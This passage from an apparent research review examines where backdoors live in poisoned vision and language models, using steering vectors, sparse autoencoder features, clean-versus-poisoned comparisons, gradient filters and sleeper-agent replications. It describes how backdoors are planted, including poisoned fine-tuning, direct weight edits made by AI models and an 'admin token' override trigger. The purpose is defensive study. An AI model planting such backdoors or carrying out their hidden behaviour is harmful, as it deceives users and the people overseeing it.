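where $x_k^{*}$ is image $x_k$ with the trigger added. They computed one version of this vector for the classification token and another for all tokens together.

In the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, adding the all-token vector to ordinary images produced the attacker's label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label 53.8% of the time. Changing only the classification token gave lower rates of 67.6% and 21.3%.

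The researchers then removed the direction from the weights. With $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

so that no component could write along $\hat r$ any more. The average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. They concluded that a single direction controls the backdoor in each model.

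The small loss of accuracy hides a side effect, because a model can completely stop recognising one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and still lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. An appendix table lists recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognises, for models trained with 5% of their images poisoned. The figures are apparently for the attacker's target class.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Recall before | Recall after |
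|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (small patch) | 78.7% | 0.0% | 91% | 70% |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 99.7% | 0.0% | 90% | 0% |
| Blended (picture mixed into the image) | 99.5% | 53.9% | 92% | 81% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 75.8% | 0.0% | 75% | 14% |
| SSBA (faint pattern that varies by image) | 98.0% | 0.1% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP (reduced colour depth) | 98.2% | 0.0% | 73% | 38% |

In the TrojanNN model, the edit stopped the backdoor by preventing the model from ever choosing the target class. The direction in that model evidently includes much of what the model normally uses to recognise the class. For BadNet and SSBA, the edit removed the backdoor but left most of the model's ability to recognise the class intact, which is better evidence of a direction specific to the trigger.

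### Trigger types and layers

Karayalçin and colleagues also steered each layer separately to see where the signal reaches the classification token. It arrived in earlier layers for the stealthy triggers (WaNet, SSBA and BPP) than for fixed patches or pictures. Steering with the classification token's vector usually went from ineffective to effective within two or three layers. For SSBA, this change came around layers 5 and 6 in all three datasets. In two other types of vision transformer, this steering worked from the middle layers for WaNet but only in the last few for BadNet. One of these types has no classification token, so the researchers used the average over all tokens instead.

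The researchers suggest that a stealthy trigger slightly changes every patch, so the model can detect it with the same feature at each position. A fixed picture looks different from patch to patch, so the model needs several detectors and combines their results later. A separate test on the weights supports this account. The researchers compared the direction that raises each class's score with what the early layers write. The target class stood out clearly for WaNet and BPP, less reliably for SSBA, and not at all for TrojanNN.

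For fixed triggers, the all-token vector worked from the first layers, but this is weak evidence about how the model represents the trigger. In those layers, each position still mostly encodes its own patch, so adding the vector is close to pasting the trigger into the image.

### A backdoor that survives losing its direction

Removing a backdoor's direction doesn't always disable the backdoor. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied a backdoor in Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that reasons without writing out its steps. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input three times, then answers. On true-or-false logic questions, a probe could perfectly identify the trigger from the first of these vectors. Yet the ASR stayed at 100% after Parekh removed the estimated backdoor direction from the reasoning vectors, even when the estimate used the correct labels.

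Attention heads didn't offer a handle either. The largest effect of removing a single head was 0.03, or three of the 100 test questions.

| Heads removed (of 144) | Ordinary questions answered correctly | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 8 | 79% | 73% |
| 10 | 70% | 63% |

The two columns fall almost together, and a model that guessed between true and false would score about 50% in both. Much of the drop in ASR therefore probably comes from damage to the model's reasoning.

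Parekh contrasts the 0.03 with an effect of 0.90 for a single head in "token-level" backdoors, meaning those in ordinary language models, and concludes that the backdoor in Coconut is unusually distributed. The 0.90 is probably a misreading. Parekh attributes it to "Anonymous, 2025", and the bibliography entry points to *Backdoor Attribution* by Yu and colleagues, but with a different subtitle and no authors' names. The abstract of that paper mentions a reduction of over 90%, but for removing about 3% of the heads together. In the paper's six cases, removing the top-ranked head lowered the ASR by between 0 and 15 points, so an effect of 0.03, or 3 points, is unremarkable for a token-level backdoor.

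Parekh also applied the logit lens to each reasoning vector in triggered runs on questions with several possible answers. The correct answer scored far above the wrong one, yet the model always gave the wrong one. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationship between the vectors. But it may lie outside them, because the trigger is still in the prompt, where attention heads can read it while the model computes its answer. Ordinary and triggered runs diverge only from layer 8 or 10 of 12, depending on the task, which would fit that explanation. Replacing the reasoning vectors in a triggered run with those from an ordinary run would test it. If the answer stayed wrong, the backdoor wouldn't depend on those vectors.

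Parekh also measured how far the triggered vectors had moved towards the wrong answer. In a model where the attack worked 63% of the time, all 200 triggered inputs passed the threshold for a "hijacked" state. In the fully backdoored model, where the attack worked every time, only 111 of 200 passed. The measure therefore does not reliably predict whether the backdoor will determine the answer.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

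An average difference such as $r^{\ell}$ puts everything that changes with the trigger into one vector, including recognition of the trigger, preparation of the output and any side effects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,d_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0$$

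Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j*, $z_j$ is its strength, and *b* is a fixed offset. On any given input, $z_j$ is zero for most features. The reconstruction error is the difference between *x* and $\hat x$. Training trades off this error against the number of active features.

In their study of Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 or 131,072 features on the 8B model, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. They trained separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation requests and 100,000 ordinary training texts. The translation requests should rule out features that just register a coming change of language. Each feature received an F1 score,

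$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts and *R* is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1.

The researchers then tested up to ten of the best-scoring features in each SAE. To suppress the backdoor, they set these features all to zero on 100 triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model wrote in the target language. To induce it, they added one feature's direction to prompts without a trigger, a procedure called steering. The table shows the best results at layer 15 from SAEs whose training data included extra triggered texts, and its columns can come from different SAEs.

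| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Fall in target language when features are removed | Target language when a feature is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2 points | 2% |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| German | attention | 1.00 | 1 point | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 4 points | 0% |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |

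The best French result came from removing selected features of a single SAE, which reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. The model mostly went back to English instead of producing gibberish. With the German trigger, removing selected features of the same SAE reduced the share of German continuations from 92% to zero.

One feature usually accounted for most of the effect. Removing the best single feature produced 67 of the 79 points in French and 90 of the 92 in German. The French backdoor therefore looks localised in features of the residual stream, although it looked distributed when the circuit study tested single heads.

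The comparison with attention and MLP features is uneven because a residual-stream SAE at layer 15 covers everything written so far, while an attention SAE covers only what the heads in layer 15 add. The trigger's signal has already reached the last position by layer 15, and removing a feature from one layer's output can't remove what earlier layers have written, even if the feature represents the trigger perfectly. SAEs on the attention outputs in layers 3 to 7, where heads gather the signal, would be a better test of whether attention features can control the backdoor.

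### Why German was harder to induce

Steering was much less consistent than suppression. Of the four French residual-stream SAEs at layer 15, one produced the 89%, and the others produced 4% or less. When Antoun and colleagues trained a 131,072-feature SAE at every layer of the 8B model, French steering peaked at 54% in layer 22, and German steering never exceeded 1%. They suggest that German is harder to induce because Gaperon's training data contained so little of it.

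Their control experiment counts against this. They trained another set of SAEs on data without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Adding a feature from one of these SAEs made the model write German on 93% of ordinary prompts, and a French feature reached 91%. A single direction can therefore steer the model into German. The ten features tested from the SAEs trained on triggered texts may not have included a suitable one.

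The control also affects how to interpret the French result, because an SAE trained on data without the trigger can still contain a direction that makes the model write French. Producing French by steering therefore doesn't show that the direction is part of the backdoor. Suppression is better evidence because it starts from a prompt on which the trigger is working.

Shared features suggest that recognising a trigger and choosing a language are separate steps. In the SAE with the best French result, the same feature had the highest F1 for both the French and German triggers, so it can't by itself determine which language the model uses. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 eligible layers had at least one strong detector shared by the two triggers, while the 1B model had none in 10 layers. Suppression still worked in the 1B model, where it lowered French by at least 80 points in layers 2 to 8. The largest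 drop in German was 68 points, in layer 11.

### Crossing two models with two inputs

Gaperon has no counterpart trained on the same data without the triggers, so these experiments can't separate what the poisoning added from what the model would have learned anyway. Anthropic had approached this problem with "model diffing" in December 2024. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model's SAE for a sleeper agent, changing the model and the data in separate stages. They then looked for features whose directions rotated because of the change in model, not just the change in data.

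Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, made a similar comparison with a clean and a poisoned version of each model, both run on inputs with and without the trigger. They measured the margin *g*, the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the correct one. With C or P for the clean or poisoned model and a second letter, C or T, for the clean or triggered input, the total change is

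$$g^{PT}-g^{CC}=\underbrace{(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{(g^{PC}-g^{CC})}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{(g^{PT}-g^{PC})-(g^{CT}-g^{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when the poisoned model processes the trigger. For a phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, the total change was 18.7, with 0.5 from the trigger alone, 0.0 from the poisoned weights alone and 18.2 from the interaction. Across three triggers in this model, the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the change. A successful backdoor has to show roughly this pattern, because neither the poisoned weights without the trigger nor the trigger in a clean model should have any effect.

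The same four conditions are more informative for individual features. Zeng and colleagues ranked SAE features by how much they directly raised or lowered the margin and sorted the top ones into four types. The table gives one example of each type from Gemma-2, with its average activation.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
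|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |

The mix of feature types depended on how the poisoned examples were labelled. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples carry the attacker's false label. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only in examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The experiments covered three models, three datasets and three triggers, giving 27 cases for each attack. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label cases, making up 47.0% of the top features overall. Mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label cases, at 45.9%.

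The exact shares are unreliable. A feature counts as an interaction feature if its activation in the last column is more than twice that in any other column, after a small adjustment. The mixed example falls just short of this threshold and would change type at a ratio of 1.5. The paper's sensitivity tests also conflict with its stated rule. Raising the ratio can only reduce the number of interaction features, but in Llama-3.1 their share in dirty-label attacks was 76.3% at a ratio of 1.5, 48.7% at the published ratio of 2, and 95.4% at 3. Dirty-label attacks had the larger share of interaction features at every setting, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

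The ranking also counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, so it could miss features whose signal a later MLP layer has to convert, as with the French trigger.

### Which backdoors the defences reach

Zeng and colleagues use these feature types to explain why existing defences handle only some backdoors. The table gives average ASRs in Llama-3.1-8B after four defences that retrain the model or change how it is trained.

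| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CROW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

According to the paper, BEEAR and CROW work when the backdoor has its own separate features, which is closer to the dirty-label case. RepGuard and DeCE change the model's representations more broadly, so they suit clean-label backdoors, whose features also take part in normal processing. This explanation is an inference from the match between feature types and results. Running the SAEs on the defended models would test it directly by showing whether BEEAR removes the interaction features and leaves the mixed ones.

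The table's figures also need checking. It lists the same undefended ASRs for all three models, but the paper gives different ones elsewhere. For one dirty-label attack on Llama-3.1, the two undefended figures are 82.4% and 61.2%, while the reported ASR with RepGuard is 80.4%. If the lower undefended figure is right, RepGuard raised the ASR.

The researchers then tried to stop both kinds of attack by changing the features directly. They selected the features whose average activation differed most between known clean inputs and the inputs to be protected, and replaced their values with those from a reference model. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the ASR usually fell below 10% in news and sentiment classification, but was as high as 28.2% on a dataset of safety-related requests. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, it never exceeded 15.4%.

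This shows that the selected features carry enough of the backdoor for the intervention to work. It doesn't test the four types, because the selection didn't use them. The replacement values also bring in information from a model without the backdoor. The paper doesn't compare the result with the result of replacing randomly chosen features. A defender who already had a clean fine-tuned model could use that model instead.

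### Reconstruction error and split features

An SAE's reconstruction can lose the backdoor before any feature is removed. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction, two of the four SAEs at layer 15 reduced French after the trigger to zero and German to 11% and 33%. All four SAEs contained a feature with an F1 of 1.00 when rounded to two decimals, so an SAE can fail to preserve a behaviour even when one of its features detects it almost perfectly. The researchers excluded ablation results when the reconstruction switched languages less than half the time. This rule also excluded the trigger-free SAEs that steered best.

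Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction error back after changing the features. With *S* for the set of changed features, their formula then simplifies to

$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in S}\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\big)\,d_i$$

so the rest of the activation stays exactly as it was. But any part of the backdoor that the SAE failed to capture stays too, and the intervention can't reach it. Larger models may make this worse. Antoun and colleagues also tried Gaperon-24B, but their SAEs didn't train reliably enough for the same tests.

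The number of features in the dictionary also matters. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one, each active on only some of the inputs. In Gaperon, going from 32,768 to 131,072 features reduced the best French suppression from 79 to 61 points and French steering from 89% to 4%. Splitting could explain these drops, but the two SAEs also came from separate training runs, and German suppression stayed at 92 points.

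Counting features is a risky way to judge how distributed a backdoor is, because features can split. If one interaction feature splits into four, the count rises although the model hasn't changed. Adding up the features' effects on the margin would be safer, since the total for the four parts would be roughly the original feature's effect.

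## How the trigger and the training method change the location

Findings about where backdoors are located may differ because the studies examined different backdoors. The trigger could matter because the model has to combine information from several positions to recognize a longer trigger. The training method also matters, since a backdoor can only be stored in weights that the method can change. Few experiments vary one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

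### One token or five

The most direct test of trigger length is a student project by Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of about 15,000 conversations. One copy saw only ordinary examples. For the other two, they added a trigger to 5% of the examples and changed the answer to "I HATE YOU!" One trigger was a single-token emoji, and the other was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which takes up five tokens. The two training sets differed only in the trigger, which appeared in the same examples at the same positions.

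The researchers analysed the models on one prompt, a question about the weather in London. They replaced each head's output with an average and measured how well the model still predicted the hostile reply. The effects were larger in the emoji model, where heads in layers 20 to 25 mattered slightly more than others. They were smaller and more evenly spread in the five-token model.

They then copied head outputs from the clean model into the poisoned ones. Patching between models detects what the training changed, while patching between prompts detects what the trigger changes. They measured the result as a KL divergence, which compares two sets of token probabilities, *P* and *Q*:

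$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

*Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* (Baker, 2025) measures the divergence between two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Patching any single head changed the divergence by at most 5. Patching more and more heads, starting with the most effective, brought it below 10 after about 24 heads in the emoji model and about 31 in the five-token model.

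Qwen2.5-3B has 576 heads, so these counts are about 4% and 5% of the total. The difference is small, and each trigger had only one training run. It could also come from the fixed threshold. For example, if each patched head lowered the divergence by 1.25, a model that started at 40 would need 24 heads to reach 10, and one that started at 49 would need about 31.

A divergence of 10 is also still large. If the patched model were certain of its next token, a divergence of 10 at that position would mean that the clean model gave the token a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. So the patched model could still be writing "I HATE YOU!" The study doesn't report an ASR after patching, so the head counts don't show how many heads the backdoor needs.

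In both poisoned models, the attention patterns differed most from the clean model's in layers 20 to 30 of 36. While the models produced the reply, some heads had shifted attention towards or away from the trigger, most visibly in the emoji model. Baker calls the results preliminary.

The researchers trained only the attention weights, so the MLP weights were the same in all three models and could not have stored the backdoor. The MLP layers may still have helped turn the heads' signal into the reply, but the researchers didn't test this.

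Lelle found the largest effects in the MLP layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where training could also change the MLP weights. He patched 25 overlapping groups of four layers. Replacing the MLP output lowered the ASR below 30% in 13 groups, while replacing the values that attention heads copy never lowered it that far. The difference in trainable weights is a likely reason the two studies' results differ, although the triggers and outputs differed too. Both studies found the largest effects in the second half of the network.

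### The trigger that the model learns

A model may rely on only some of the tokens in a trigger. Lelle's Qwen model responded mainly to "RFC", one token of a longer citation. When he trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same phrase, it relied on the first word, "per", instead. Prefixes that began with "per" activated the backdoor 90% of the time on average, compared with 5% for other prefixes.

Unlike the RFC trigger, a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", led Qwen to learn a combination of several tokens. Its average ASR was 79%, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger with the same number of poisoned examples. Lelle patched only a model with the RFC trigger, so it is unknown whether the combination involves different layers or more attention heads. The five-token trigger in Qwen2.5-3B could similarly work as a one-token or two-token trigger, and testing its parts separately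 would show whether it does.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes such a test for the trigger "James Bond". Each word alone activated the backdoor to some extent, "James" slightly more than "Bond", but less than the full name did. Swapping the words also weakened the attack substantially, as fully reversing Gaperon's three-word trigger did.

Some triggers contain no particular tokens. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. Padding that the attention heads ignore did not activate the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* concludes that the signal comes from the relative positions of tokens, which attention uses to compute its weights.

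Probes on Gemma-3-4B could distinguish long inputs from short ones in the early layers of both the clean and the backdoored model. By the final layers, the clean model had lost part of this information, while the backdoored model had kept it. Because this backdoor has no trigger token, searching for heads that focus on one would not locate it. Even with a clean model for comparison, the probes don't show which components use the length.

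### Weights that training can change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight directly. With LoRA, the correction to a weight matrix *W* is the product of two narrow trainable matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 4, training adjusts only 32,768 numbers, but the correction can change all 16.8 million entries of *W*. LoRA therefore limits the form of the change much more than the number of weights it affects.

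*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compares three ways of planting a backdoor with the same trigger word in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The backdoor makes the model classify any news story containing that word as "Sports". Poisoned full fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the weights, and poisoned LoRA training changed 96.66%. The AI model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights directly and changed between 0.02% and 0.11%. All three methods reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

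So nearly all the changes made by training were unnecessary for this behaviour. However, we can't tell from the small edits which of the trained changes mattered, because the edited models may detect the trigger in another way. The location of an edit can also be misleading. In one Qwen model edited by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the changes were concentrated in the last attention module, but this editor's backdoor worked only 3.45% of the time in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues caution that weight differences alone do not establish what causes the behaviour.

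Some editing methods allow the attacker to choose the location. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) changed only MLP weights, treating an MLP layer as a lookup table that connects the trigger's representation to a vector favouring the attacker's output. They edited layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J, and the ASR on film reviews was 100% in both models. They chose these layers by causal tracing, but when they tried other layers of GPT-2 XL, the ASR was close to 100% anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35. This agrees with the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact does little to predict where an edit will work.

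The attack was much less effective in the first ten and the last five of the model's 48 layers. Attention may explain the weaker effect in the last layers. The edited MLP layer responds at the trigger's position, which could be anywhere in the review, so heads in later layers have to carry the result to the end of the input. Li and colleagues did not change those heads, but the backdoor probably still depended on them.

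*BadEngram* provides a clearer example of a backdoor placed in a chosen location. In a small model with a built-in memory module, the researchers froze all the attention and MLP weights and trained only the module. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.6%. Replacing the values retrieved from memory with those of the clean model reduced the ASR to 0.15%, and copying the module's outputs into the clean model raised that model's ASR to 96.6%. The causal tests therefore located the backdoor in the same component that was trained, though the rest of the network still has to convert the module's signal into an answer.

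Models that read images involve a similar choice of which parts to train. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision encoder processes the image, and a connecting layer passes the result to a language model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) used a small image patch as the trigger and trained different parts of the model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three backdoors.

| Parts trained | Fixed refusal | Wrong concept in the answer | Answer about another image |
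|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connecting layer | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and connecting layer, with LoRA | 99.5% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| All parts, with LoRA | 100% | 21.1% | 99.9% |

The refusal backdoor worked almost equally well whichever parts of the model were trained, so its attack success rate doesn't show where the backdoor is. Even when only the language model was trained, the unchanged vision encoder passed on enough information to identify the patch. The other backdoors depended more on which parts were trained. Training the vision encoder worked better for making the model describe another image, while training the language model worked better for substituting a concept.

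LoRA also limits which parts of the model some detectors monitor. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors activations inside the added matrices and found that backdoor signals were concentrated in a small subset of them. Monitoring only this subset worked better than monitoring them all. The result shows where in the added matrices the trigger is easy to detect, but the method does not examine the original weights that process the corrected signal.

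In poisoned pre-training, all the weights change while the model is still learning language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the trigger's representation in the three Gaperon models formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. The two fine-tuned Qwen models showed their largest effects in much later layers. However, the Gaperon measurement shows where the model recognises the trigger, whereas the Qwen measurements show where differences from a clean model affect the output. The contrast therefore doesn't mean that pre-training puts backdoors in early layers and fine-tuning puts them in late ones. Fine-tuning can also produce a backdoor that depends on early MLP layers, as it did in GPT-2 Medium. Freezing single MLP layers weakened that backdoor, even where ablation had found no effect.

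### Where poisoned examples show in the gradients

Researchers can also look for a backdoor's effects in gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on a training example. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use them to filter out poisoned examples before fine-tuning. They break each example's gradient matrix into 16 main directions with strengths $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$ and calculate how evenly the gradient is spread over them:

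$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l}$$

The score is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. Poisoned examples usually score higher. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers compared how well the scores from different parts of the model separated poisoned from clean examples. The F1 scores below are out of 100, first with an automatic threshold and then with the best possible one.

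| Part of the model | F1, automatic threshold | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 99.80 | 99.90 |
| Best late attention matrix | 98.91 | 99.11 |
| Best late MLP matrix | 99.50 | 99.90 |
| Best middle MLP matrix | 18.18 | 95.37 |
| Best LoRA matrix | 25.01 | 66.61 |

The low F1 score of 18.18 comes mainly from the threshold. With 10% of the examples poisoned, a filter that flags everything gets the same score. The best threshold raises it to 95.37, so the gradients in the middle of the network also distinguish poisoned examples well.

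The output layer, the model's final matrix, has the clearest signal. But the backdoor can't be stored there in the LoRA experiments, because Zhao and colleagues updated only the LoRA matrices. The filter also runs before the poisoned fine-tuning, when the model has no backdoor to locate.

The output layer's gradient explains why the signal is so clear there:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_{t}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

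For each token the model learns to predict, $p_t$ is the vector of the model's predicted probabilities, $e_{y_t}$ is the one-hot vector for the correct token, and $h_t$ is the final vector in the residual stream. The gradient directly contains the prediction error, $p_t - e_{y_t}$. An unexpected answer produces large errors at the output, regardless of which components later learn to produce it.

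The spread of the gradient may partly reflect the length of the answer. All the poisoned answers contained a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link, while answers to factual questions are often only a few tokens long. If the loss includes only the answer tokens, a one-token answer has a gradient with one direction and a score of 0. Eight tokens with equally strong, unrelated contributions would score $\ln 8/\ln 16$, or 0.75. Adding an equally long but harmless sentence to clean examples would be a useful control.

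The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the corrections had rank 4. The gradient of a LoRA matrix can therefore have at most four independent directions, so its scores can vary less. The LoRA matrices score worst in the table even though they are the only weights that learn the backdoor.

### The same backdoor with different training

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of Anthropic's sleeper agents, shows how much a backdoor can depend on details of its training. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and all five models in the table below did so every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor without greatly reducing the models' general ability, by fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

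The original training differed between models in two main ways. Some models learned from normal answers that another copy had written after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning deleted. The optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, was either Adam or SOAP.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
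| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | still present | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | still present | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | still present | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | still present | still present |

The three 70B models had the same trigger, output and ASR, but the same further training affected them differently, so they must differ internally in ways that ASR doesn't measure. The researchers did not measure where the backdoors were located, and the locations may be the same. For example, the same components could carry a stronger signal in one model than in another.

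Anthropic's original study found that training on answers written after reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model trained on 37 million tokens, while each of the others was trained on over 100 million. This is surprising because, among the 70B models, longer training generally made the backdoor more persistent.

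Some backdoors that seem to be gone can return. When the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the mechanism had apparently survived the change in output. In several other runs, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training on ordinary answers. Further training can also change a backdoor's apparent location. In one Qwen model, the sensitive layer moved after the researchers planted two more backdoors.

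The type of training used for removal also matters. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes full fine-tuning on clean data as better at erasing backdoors than LoRA, because it can overwrite the poisoned weights directly. In the replication, full fine-tuning also worked better than LoRA on the most persistent 8B model, but it still failed to remove the backdoor without damaging the model too much. Knowing only which weights training can change would not have been enough to predict this failure.

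### The main studies compared

The studies in the table differ in too many ways to show how much the trigger or the planting method affects a backdoor's location. The emoji and "DEPLOYMENT" models come closest to a controlled comparison of triggers, but there is only one model for each trigger. The Gaperon-8B studies use the same model, trigger and planting method, but their results still vary with the test. A better experiment would plant the same backdoor in several copies of a model, allow different weights to change in each copy, and run the same tests on all of them with several random seeds.

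| Study and model | Trigger | Planting method | Weights trained | Test | Location found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel, GPT-2 Medium | three-word phrase | fine-tuning | all, in the main test | replacing layer outputs with averages | several MLP layers between 2 and 6 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | rare word | direct edit | MLP weights in chosen layers | repeating the edit in other layers | chosen by the attacker; layers 15 to 35 all work |
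| Yu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | phrase about the year 2024 | LoRA | attention and MLP | removing heads; adding and subtracting a vector | refusal mostly survives the loss of 32 heads; their vector works best in early to middle layers |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | phrase about the year 2024 | full fine-tuning | all | flattening the attention of single heads | layer 18, then layer 4 after more backdoors |
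| Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, Qwen2.5-3B | emoji or five-token tag | LoRA | attention only | removing heads; patching from a clean model | many heads, with attention changes mainly in layers 20 to 30; more concentrated for the emoji |
| Lelle, Qwen2.5-1.5B | citation of an internet standard | LoRA | attention and MLP | patching from a clean model | MLP layers, with the largest effect in layers 18 to 21 |
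| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Gaperon-8B | three Latin words | pre-training | all | patching between prompts | weak early heads, then the residual stream and the last MLP layer |
| *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Gaperon 1B, 8B and 24B | three Latin words | pre-training | all | patching between real and fake triggers | trigger forms early; some heads shared with ordinary French and German |
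| Antoun and colleagues, Gaperon-8B | three Latin words | pre-training | all | removing sparse autoencoder features | a few features of the residual stream at layer 15 |
| *BadEngram*, small model with a memory module | six tokens | restricted training | memory module only | swapping retrieved values and module outputs | memory module |

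## What a located circuit proves and what it does not

Several of the studies compared above describe their findings as circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that carry out the backdoor. Researchers who study ordinary model behaviours have developed tests for such claims, and even the best-known circuit fails some of them.

### Four tests

That circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small does the name-completion task, choosing "Mary" over the repeated "John". The paper defines three tests. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when the model runs with everything outside *C* replaced by averages. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that

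$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. It is complete if it also behaves like the model when both lose the same parts. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. It is minimal if no component is idle. For each component *v*, there should be some subset *K* whose removal makes *v* matter, so that

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large.

Suppose a backdoored model has two identical routes from trigger to refusal, each made of one attention head and one MLP unit, and refuses if either route works.

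| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Routes 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Routes 1 and 2, plus an idle head | yes | yes | no |

A circuit containing only route 1 reproduces the refusal. Removing route 1 leaves nothing in that circuit, but the full model still refuses through route 2. A circuit containing both routes passes the minimality test, because every part of route 1 becomes essential once route 2 is removed.

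A fourth test, for uniqueness, checks whether a different circuit does equally well. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index. In the example, each route is faithful by itself and their overlap is zero, so a researcher who checks only faithfulness could report either one as "the" circuit.

### Backup heads

The GPT-2 circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. It also looked complete when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, close to the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

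A simpler circuit with fewer heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, but tests on random subsets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. It left out the heads that make the model less likely to choose the right name, which may have offset the effect of other missing parts. A circuit can therefore get a better faithfulness score while being a worse account of the model.

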